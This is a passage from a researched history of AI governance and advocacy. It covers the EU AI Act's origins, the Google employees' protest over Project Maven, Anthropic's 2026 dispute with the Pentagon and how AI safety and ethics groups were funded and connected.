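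The committee also recommended that Britain convene a global summit on AI. The government held one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but the recommendation probably did not lead to it. The summit came five years later, under a different prime minister, after ChatGPT and that spring's warnings about extinction had made the subject urgent.

Opinion in the Lords has also changed. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government replied that its AI institute had tested more than 30 leading models and would help to distribute up to £15 million for alignment research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

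### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The British government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017, before the Lords had finished their inquiry. Belfield credits the AI community with proposing the centre and campaigning for it. But in June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy, Britain's national academies for science and the humanities, had already called for a similar body to oversee how organisations use data.

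The people involved certainly knew one another. The Ditchley Foundation's *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists Baroness Rock of the Lords committee, the official in charge of data ethics and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER among the participants at a conference that December. The director's note on the meeting calls regulation premature, as the Lords did four months later. Many of the committee's other witnesses could have given it the same advice, so this agreement doesn't show that the conference influenced the committee.

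The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation advised ministers and published a detailed review of bias in algorithms in 2020, but it had no power over companies. The government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024.

### The letter against robot personhood

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots a legal status similar to that of companies, which are legal persons and can therefore own property, sign contracts and be sued. The aim was to settle who pays when a robot causes damage. A victim who sues for negligence usually must show that someone could have foreseen the harm, which may be impossible if the robot learned its behaviour after leaving the factory. The Parliament also wanted compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

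On 5 April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter urging the Commission to reject the idea. They thought science fiction had distorted the Parliament's picture of robots, and argued that no existing form of personhood would fit. If robots had the status of human beings, they could claim human rights such as dignity or pay. The status of a company would not work either, because a company has people who direct it and act on its behalf.

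Many signatories also feared that manufacturers would use the new status to escape responsibility. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian and is itself the defendant, the victim can collect only what the robot owns, which may be nothing. Insurance would solve this problem, but the case for personhood is still weak because a law can require the manufacturer or owner to buy insurance without making the robot a legal person. The legal scholar Chris Reed similarly told the Lords that the law always applies to people and how they use technology.

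The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself decided that AI systems did not need it. The signatories got what they wanted, but their letter may only have confirmed the Commission's doubts, since the Commission had not acted on the idea in the 14 months before they wrote.

### From the EU expert group to the AI Act

The advice that most clearly influenced law came from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, appointed in June 2018. Its 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society, and included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and FLI, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, an organiser of the San Juan conference.

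One of the group's members, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in April 2019 that industry dominated the group, which had only four ethicists. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and the chair, a former president of Nokia, wanted the phrase removed. The published guidelines describe these uses only as "critical concerns". Metzinger was involved in the dispute, but the softer wording supports his account.

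The group's voluntary guidelines contained seven requirements for trustworthy AI. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it said that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were "derived from" these guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. High-risk systems include programs that select job applicants or decide who receives welfare benefits. The Commission's statement is much stronger evidence of the guidelines' influence than a resemblance between the texts would be, because the Commission named its source.

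| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | What the AI Act of 2024 made of it |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to supervise a high-risk system and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must be accurate, reliable and secure |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers must manage the quality of their data; older EU law covers most privacy questions |
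| Transparency | Developers must explain a system's abilities and limits to the organisations using it |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers must look for bias in their data and correct it |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Developers must keep records and manage risks, and can face fines |

One of the two red lines Metzinger named was large-scale scoring of individuals. The group recommended banning it in June 2019, and the Act prohibits harmful forms of social scoring by governments and companies. His other red line was autonomous weapons, which the Act does not cover because it exempts military systems.

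The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed that August, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The expert group had little influence on these rules, since legislators added them after the Commission's 2021 proposal. FLI had lobbied for such rules, but the release of ChatGPT during the negotiations also gave legislators an obvious reason to want them.

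The duties for high-risk systems, the part that came most directly from the expert group, do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, July 2026). A company selling software that ranks job applicants therefore has about a year before it must meet them.

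## The Google employees' protest over Project Maven

In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees demanded that the company stop helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone video, and Google let its Project Maven contract expire. Employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote similar letters that year, with much less success. The EU has since exempted military systems from its AI Act, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty.

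### What Google supplied

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than the military's analysts could watch. On 26 April Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, created a team to automate part of the job. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the first task of processing drone video from the campaign against ISIS. A Department of Defense article mentions 38 classes of objects that the software should recognise. A neural network trained on labelled footage would find these objects in new video. Analysts could then watch only the minutes in which a vehicle appeared, instead of hours of empty road.

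Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor of ECS Federal. Google later told Conger and Cameron, for *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that it was providing access to TensorFlow, its free software for building neural networks, for use on unclassified data. It said the technology flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". If Google had supplied nothing else, its withdrawal would have made little difference, since anyone can download TensorFlow.

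But Google was also supplying its engineers' work. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an internal timeline, according to which a Google team visited an air force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. The engineers kept improving it with the military and were considering harder tasks than detecting and classifying objects.

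Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth "only" 9 million dollars. The leaked emails, written in September 2017, give Google's share as 15 million over 18 months. In one, Aileen Black, a sales executive, wrote that she expected spending to reach 250 million a year. The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, though Black may have meant the budget of the whole programme. She also called Maven "directly related" to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to 10 billion dollars over ten years.

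In the emails, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, also warned that the story would be "red meat to the media" and reminded her colleagues that Musk had talked about AI causing a third world war. The contract prevented either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. Black thought the news would get out eventually and suggested that Google announce it first, but the company did not.

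### The letter to Sundar Pichai

In late February 2018 someone shared information about the project on an internal mailing list, and Gizmodo published the story on 6 March. Greene assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Many were not satisfied, and over 3,000 signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which became public on 4 April. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces it in full. The employees asked Pichai to cancel the project immediately, and to publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

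The employees argued that Greene had excluded only the most direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help fly drones and launch weapons. They also expected the contract to damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit. Their second demand was much broader than that of the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, because "warfare technology" could include software that leaves every decision to a person.

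Google held debates with speakers on both sides, but did not change its position. In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning and that nearly 4,000 had signed the letter. Some of those leaving objected to AI in drone warfare, while others thought executives had stopped listening. One realised they could no longer honestly recommend Google to job seekers.

More than 90 academics published a supporting letter the same day, ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. Lucy Suchman, Peter Asaro and the former Google employee Lilly Irani helped write it, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. By 25 June it had 1,179 signatures. Bengio, Selman and Walsh signed, and so did Crawford, who had called fears of superintelligence a distraction.

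Google had said that the technology was "intended to save lives", and better image analysis might help the military avoid hitting the wrong vehicle. The academics replied that accuracy was not the main problem. In a "signature strike" the military attacks people because their behaviour, seen from the air, resembles that of militants. Even software that recognises every truck correctly cannot show whether the driver is a fighter. The academics also feared that commanders who came to trust the software would reduce human review and eventually let drones attack by themselves.

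They asked Google to pledge not to take part in developing, making, trading or using autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's pledge that July used almost the same words. DeepMind signed it, but its parent company did not.

### The June decision and the AI Principles

On 1 June Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She also said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Her explanation is unusually direct evidence that a protest changed a company's decision, though the backlash included bad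 press as well as the employees' letter. The employees did not get the immediate cancellation they had asked for.

A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which list seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy.

| Excluded technology | What the wording still allowed |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause "overall harm" | Risky projects, if Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks |
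| Weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause or directly facilitate injury | Software with another main purpose that also helps people to choose targets |
| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Other surveillance, including for armies; Google did not specify the norms |
| Technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Uses whose legality is disputed, such as some drone strikes |

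It is unclear whether these rules would have excluded Maven. Its software labelled images, and a person decided what to do about them, so Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was analysis. A critic could have answered that finding a target directly facilitates the attack on it. Google also said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

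The employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google adopted a narrower one that it would interpret itself. Google called its principles "concrete standards" but gave no outsider the right to check how it applied them. It also said it would adapt its approach as it learned, so it could change the principles whenever it wanted.

In October Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI. It said it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. The second reason might have been enough on its own, because Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, had no cloud service for secret data. Google also said it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers,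 according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a successor to JEDI among four companies, including Google.

### Dragonfly and the walkout

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Employees signed an internal letter about its "urgent moral and ethical issues". Pichai replied that the plans were at a very early stage and that the service could answer well over 99% of searches, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Employees urge Google to drop Chinese 'Dragonfly' project over human rights concerns* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that employees published a second letter on 27 November and that more than 240 had signed it that day. They wrote that, because of Maven and Dragonfly, they no longer believed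 Google put its values above its profits.

A Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). Human-rights groups and politicians from both American parties had also opposed the project, so the employees deserve only part of the credit. Two of the employees wrote in an email quoted by Belfield that organising against each new project "amounts to unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

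The year's largest protest was about working conditions. On 1 November some 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). One of their demands was an end to forced arbitration, which required employees to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of to court. Google soon dropped the requirement for harassment cases. *Google Will No Longer Force Workers to Arbitrate in Discrimination Cases* (Meyer, 2019) reported that the company did the same for discrimination and other disputes in February 2019.

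### The letters that failed

In June 2018 Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* explains that they were reacting to the separation of migrant children from their parents at the US border. Microsoft kept the contract. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the separation policy abhorrent but said that Microsoft's work for ICE had nothing to do with it, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Employees Are Rallying Against Their Companies’ Work With ICE* (2018).

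Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos to stop selling the company's face-recognition program, Rekognition, to police forces and to remove the data company Palantir from Amazon's cloud (Gray, 2018, *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*). Amazon did not remove Palantir, and it did not suspend sales to police until the protests of 2020. About 650 Salesforce employees objected to the border agency's use of the company's software, according to *Salesforce, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Employees Object to Government Deals* (Prison Divest, 2018). Salesforce continued to supply the agency.

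An anonymous group at Microsoft urged the company not to bid for the Pentagon's JEDI contract, but it had already submitted its bid. The website that published the group's letter confirmed to The Hill that Microsoft employees had written it (*Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*). Microsoft won the contract in 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled it two years later after a legal dispute with Amazon. Early in 2019, other Microsoft employees opposed a contract to supply the army with HoloLens headsets, which add computer images to what a soldier sees. Executives said they would continue to supply the military, according to Fortune (2019).

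The size of the protest helps to explain why Google gave way to its employees when Microsoft and Amazon did not. The 4,000 people who signed the letter at Google made up nearly 5% of its parent company's workforce, whereas just over 100 people had signed the ICE letter at Microsoft when it became public. Google also had relatively little to lose, because the Maven contract was worth 15 million dollars and would soon expire, while Microsoft and Amazon already had large government businesses and hoped to win JEDI.

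### Democracies and other suppliers

Microsoft's executives made the best case against the protesters. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote in *Technology and the US military* (2018) that the people who defend the United States should have "access to the nation's best technology". He accepted that military AI raised new ethical questions, but wanted Microsoft to address them through democratic processes. Employees who objected could move to other projects. Nadella defended the HoloLens contract similarly, saying Microsoft would keep supplying "institutions that we have elected in democracies" to defend people's freedom. On this view, voters and their representatives should decide what an army may do, without a veto from a few thousand well-paid engineers.

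*Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (Opinio Juris, 2019) called Microsoft's position a "remarkable abdication" of its responsibility to consider how customers might use its products. An election gives a government authority to act, but it does not oblige every company to sell to that government or every engineer to help it. The people whom American drones film also cannot vote in American elections. The academics who supported the Google employees said that Google collects data from people all over the world, whereas the Pentagon serves one country.

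The other common objection was that refusing is pointless because another company will take the contract. The Google employees answered that this did not make the work "any less risky for Google", and that the company could not outsource moral responsibility. The Microsoft employees who opposed JEDI wrote that they would ask workers at the next company to refuse too, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. "A race to the bottom is not an ethical position," they added. Their appeal could have stopped a contract only if workers at every capable supplier had refused, and some companies hire people who want to do military work.

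The sceptics were right that another supplier would step in, as Palantir took over much of the work on Maven. In 2024 the army gave Palantir a contract worth up to 480 million dollars for the software. The Pentagon credits Maven with helping to find targets for American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen that year, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

But the same history weakens the claim that democracies needed Google. If another supplier always steps in, an employee's refusal does the country little harm. The refusal would matter if the replacement were slower or worse, but outsiders cannot easily judge this because the Pentagon withheld all 5,000 pages of its documents on Google's work, according to The Intercept (2019).

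The employees correctly predicted that image-labelling software would be used to help with air strikes. The academics feared that Maven would soon lead to machines killing without supervision, but this has not happened, since Maven reportedly does not fire at targets it has chosen itself.

### Google's revised principles and Anthropic's refusal

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge had been the employees' main written gain from the protest, and it had lasted less than seven years. Hassabis, who had signed two open letters against autonomous weapons, explained the change in a blog post with another Google executive, James Manyika. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, much as Nadella had six years earlier.

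The next dispute began with a company's management. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense. Its contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Google employees had wanted a much broader restriction in 2018. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

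The two sides disagreed about who sets the limits. Under Hegseth's term, only the law restricts what the military may do with a model. The American government can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it into detailed profiles. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports that legal experts say this amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Anthropic's ban would have covered some uses that are currently legal.

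On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label is more typical for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached very different conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or tell contractors not to do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington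 voted 2–1 to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national-security risk. Anthropic was considering its options after the ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

### What employees elsewhere did in 2026

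Other suppliers again stepped in, this time within weeks. OpenAI and Musk's company xAI accepted contracts that allowed all lawful uses, although OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits. Some OpenAI employees protested, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

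When news leaked in April that Google was about to sign a similar contract, nearly 600 employees wrote to oppose it. Google signed anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon, and that Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. On the evidence available, Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

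The letter at Google had about 1,000 signatures by early May, roughly 0.5% of a workforce that had more than doubled since 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said the response was weaker because layoffs had made employees more cautious and because Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that people had used to organise in 2018. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract, because Google had never clearly told them.

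Google's managers also had a stronger argument than in 2018. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and the government had shown what it might do to a company that refused. Google had lost one contract and perhaps some future business by giving up Maven. Anthropic's refusal had lost it the Pentagon's business and left it with a label it was still fighting in court.

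## How the groups compared in 2018: money, leaders and aims

Most groups in the movement depended on a few large donors, though the Google protesters of 2018 needed none. The same people often helped to run several groups. The table compares ten groups at the end of 2018. Its sums are only roughly comparable, because some are yearly budgets and others are single grants.

| Group | Leader | Main funder | Budget or large grant | Main aim | Whom it addressed |
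|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever | Musk, Open Philanthropy and other donors | $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy | Safe AGI that benefits everyone | Researchers and companies |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Nick Bostrom | Open Philanthropy | $13.4 million over three years | Research on existential risk and AI governance | Researchers and states |
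| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Nate Soares | Open Philanthropy | About $4.8 million planned for 2019 | Mathematical research on alignment | Researchers |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Stuart Russell | Open Philanthropy | About $3 million planned for 2019 | Machines that learn what people want | Researchers |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Stephen Cave | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million over ten years | Research on AI's near and distant effects | Researchers and states |
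| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Max Tegmark | Elon Musk | $10 million gift for research grants | Safety research and a ban on autonomous weapons | Researchers, states and the public |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Seth Baum | Individual donors | About $140,000 spent in 2018 | Research on catastrophic risks | Researchers and states |
| Partnership on AI | Terah Lyons | Six founding companies | Multi-year company grants | Shared good practice | Companies |
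| AI Now Institute | Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker | Foundations and companies | $250,000 from the Ford Foundation | Civil rights and regulation of AI in use | States, companies and the public |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Mary Wareham | Non-governmental groups and other donors | – | A treaty against autonomous weapons | States |

The groups' aims differed most in whose consent they required. Researchers who wanted money for safety work had to convince only a donor, and Musk announced his gift days after the 2015 letter. Google's employees had to persuade one company's management. Civil rights groups could win one city at a time, as they did with bans on face recognition in 2019. General state regulation of AI required a parliamentary majority, which the EU did not secure until 2024. A weapons treaty under the UN's consensus rule required the agreement of every participating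 government, including those developing the weapons.

Some aims also conflicted. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research secret unless it had a specific reason to publish, because the results might help someone build dangerous AI. A month later AI Now asked companies to give up trade secrecy when they sold software to governments. The groups had opposite instincts about whether spreading information makes people safer, though a person could support both policies, since MIRI's covered unpublished ideas and AI Now's covered products already in use.

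### Who paid for the long-term agenda

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest funder of the long-term agenda. Between 2016 and 2018 it awarded 30 million dollars to OpenAI, 13.4 million to FHI, 5.6 million to CHAI and 3.75 million to MIRI, almost 53 million in all.

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly to gain influence over it. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a laboratory at the front of the field would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, and hoped that a partnership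 would let the two sides argue productively.

The page also discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisers about the grant, but the page does not specify which ones.

The effect of the board seat is hard to show. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. People close to the funder therefore had a say in a major decision, but staff and investors reversed it within days.

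Open Philanthropy was much less sure about MIRI, and had strong reservations about its research when it gave 500,000 dollars in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains why it gave a much larger grant a year later. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Most of the advice Open Philanthropy received still left it sceptical, but it now thought the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's policy of secrecy then made it harder for other donors to judge the work, and MIRI later named the policy as one possible reason why its 2019 fundraiser raised less, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

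Russell's centre, CHAI, depended on the same funder. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CHAI, it knew of no other likely source of substantial money. In 2021 it renewed its support with almost 12 million dollars over five years, as Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records. Open Philanthropy warned in a footnote to the OpenAI grant that an organisation with one dominant funder may end up accountable only to that funder, and to almost nobody if the funder holds back its criticism.

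### Who paid for the ethics groups

In January 2017 a group of donors launched the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with 27 million dollars. Fortune (2017) reported that LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder, gave 10 million each. The Knight Foundation gave 5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave 1 million each. Hoffman had also been one of OpenAI's founding donors, so the two agendas shared at least one donor.

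The fund's first $7.6 million went to nine organisations. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, $5.9 million went to the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The directors of both were among the fund's principals, as Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* shows. The other seven organisations shared $1.7 million, an average of about $240,000 each. They included AI Now, Access Now, the FAT ML workshop on fairness and the Leverhulme Centre. MIRI's 2017 grant was more than twice what these seven received combined.

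The Ford Foundation gave the AI Now Institute $250,000 in October 2017 for a researcher on civil rights. Companies also paid for work on present harms. Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, lists Microsoft among its funders for 2017 and the Partnership on AI for 2018. AI Now says that its current money comes only from foundations and that they do not influence its findings.

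These figures partly support Crawford's complaint that the long-term agenda attracted the money. Open Philanthropy's four recipients received nearly twice the ethics fund's endowment. But OpenAI, which received 30 million dollars of this, spent most of its money on making AI more capable. The other three grants total about 23 million, slightly less than the ethics fund. The imbalance among groups that mainly studied risks or harms was therefore smaller, and much of it was that few large grants reached small groups working on present harms.

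Some groups on the long-term side were tiny too. Governments and newspapers still cite AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, but in 2018 the group spent about 90,000 dollars and had two part-time employees. By comparison, one AI specialist with little or no industry experience could earn 300,000 to 500,000 dollars a year, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Belfield.

The sums soon grew. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave 55 million dollars for a new policy centre at Georgetown University, more than its four earlier grants combined. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI tokens worth about 665 million dollars on paper, so it no longer relied on Musk. Foundations have kept funding work on present harms. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the Omidyar Network among the backers of a 2026 programme.

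### The same people in several places

The committee that organised FLI's San Juan conference in January 2015 was the movement's most important meeting point. Russell sat on it, co-wrote the research priorities attached to that month's open letter, proposed the letter against autonomous weapons and then founded CHAI. Three other members represented their companies when the Partnership on AI began: Horvitz for Microsoft, Suleyman for DeepMind and Rossi for IBM, which she had joined from the University of Padua.

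Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI and CSER, helped pay for the San Juan meeting and spoke at it, and in 2018 he joined Rossi on the EU's expert group. Musk also spoke in San Juan, paid for FLI's grants, co-chaired OpenAI and signed the 2017 founders' letter on weapons. Both men helped fund the Asilomar conference, where they discussed superintelligence on a panel with Russell, Bostrom and Hassabis.

The Future of Life Institute's group photograph from San Juan includes many people who later became prominent. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI eleven months after the meeting. Sean Legassick later led DeepMind's ethics team, and James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey, co-wrote Google's 2025 explanation for dropping its weapons pledge. The Leverhulme Centre also drew leaders from this group. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) lists Huw Price as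 a leader in Cambridge, Bostrom as head at Oxford, Murray Shanahan as head at Imperial College and Russell as head at Berkeley. All four are in the photograph, as is Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER and helped develop the winning proposal, according to the University of Cambridge (2015).

Such a circle can act fast because its members trust one another and can gather famous signatures for a letter with a few emails. But it also makes support look broader than it is. An official who heard the same warning from FLI, CSER and a member of the EU's expert group might have heard it from Tallinn all three times.

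### Who was absent

Crawford, Whittaker, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and the founders of FAT ML do not appear in the San Juan photograph or programme, though Crawford and Whittaker attended Asilomar two years later. Specialists on biased software would have been easy to find in January 2015, since FAT ML had held its first workshop three weeks before.

Sixteen of the 17 San Juan speakers were men, as were 10 of the 11 committee members. All the speakers except Tallinn worked in the United States, Britain or Canada. Four committee members (Hassabis, Shane Legg, Suleyman and Peter Norvig) worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, and Google's chief lawyer sat on the panel about law and ethics.

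The choice of subjects is consistent with who wrote the programme, though nobody can prove that other speakers would have chosen differently. The law session covered liability for accidents, a concern for manufacturers, but not the harm to defendants when court software gives them wrong scores. No session covered the market power of large AI companies. Economists spoke about jobs, but the programme listed no trade unionists.

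Women founded or co-founded AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, and some came to the problem through their own experience, as Buolamwini did. But these groups were hardly more international. AI Now and Data & Society were in New York, and the ethics fund's two main recipients were in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Only two of the fund's first nine recipients, in Hong Kong and Rio de Janeiro, were outside Europe and the United States. Both agendas therefore gave little attention to people elsewhere, such as the low-paid workers in Kenya and the Philippines who label data for AI companies.

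### Belfield on when experts persuade

In 2020 Belfield asked why AI researchers and technology workers had won several disputes, and whether they would keep winning. He first treated them as an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and a policy aim. Nuclear strategists, for example, had helped to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Drawing on the political scientist Mai'a Cross, he listed five conditions under which such a community tends to persuade governments:

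- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent. Belfield thought the sense of crisis might fade as AI became familiar, but it grew sharply after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.
- The experts can reach decision-makers and anticipate what they will do. Belfield expected this access to last, and it has. Yet researchers had been addressing the UN weapons talks for more than a decade by November 2026, and governments had still not agreed to a treaty.
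- The issue has what Cross calls "policy field coherence". Respected figures exist, the problem involves technical systems, and the experts' goals fit the institution's existing norms. The error rates in "Gender Shades" met this condition, and IBM and Microsoft soon promised better software.
- The experts get involved early, or while officials still treat the question as technical. The EU's expert group did so in 2018, and its guidelines shaped the AI Act. Once the Act had become a political and commercial dispute, legislators postponed the very duties that came from the group.
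- The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their opponents. Belfield was least confident about this condition, especially on military work.

He also predicted that campaigners against autonomous weapons would struggle because they lacked figures on the harm, as armies had not yet used the weapons. The war in Ukraine has since produced plenty of evidence about drones, though much less about drones that choose their own targets. But the 2026 conference suggests that better figures would not have been enough, because Russia could block a treaty however persuasive the experts were. None of the five conditions covers a government's power to veto.

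A more serious problem with his account is that he defines an epistemic community as sharing a policy aim, but the groups in the table above have several aims, some of them in conflict. His definition fits the weapons campaign well, but it fits the movement as a whole only if the shared aim is as vague as taking AI's effects seriously. Even people who share that aim have written rival open letters since 2023.

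### Belfield on workers' bargaining power

Belfield then treated the same people as employees. A worker has bargaining power if refusing to agree harms the employer more than the worker. He took five sources of this power from the labour-law scholars Kenneth Dau-Schmidt and Benjamin Ellis.

| Source of power | Belfield's view in 2020 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's product | Favourable, because online services need constant upkeep and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity | Customers boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's 2026 military contract, and Altman promised to renegotiate parts of it |
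| The structure of bargaining | Unfavourable, because few workers had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements | Google dismissed dozens of workers in 2024 after protests over a contract with Israel; a California law has protected some whistleblowers at AI developers since January 2026 |
| The way the company produces | Favourable, because highly skilled staff are hard to replace | Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, and Altman returned |
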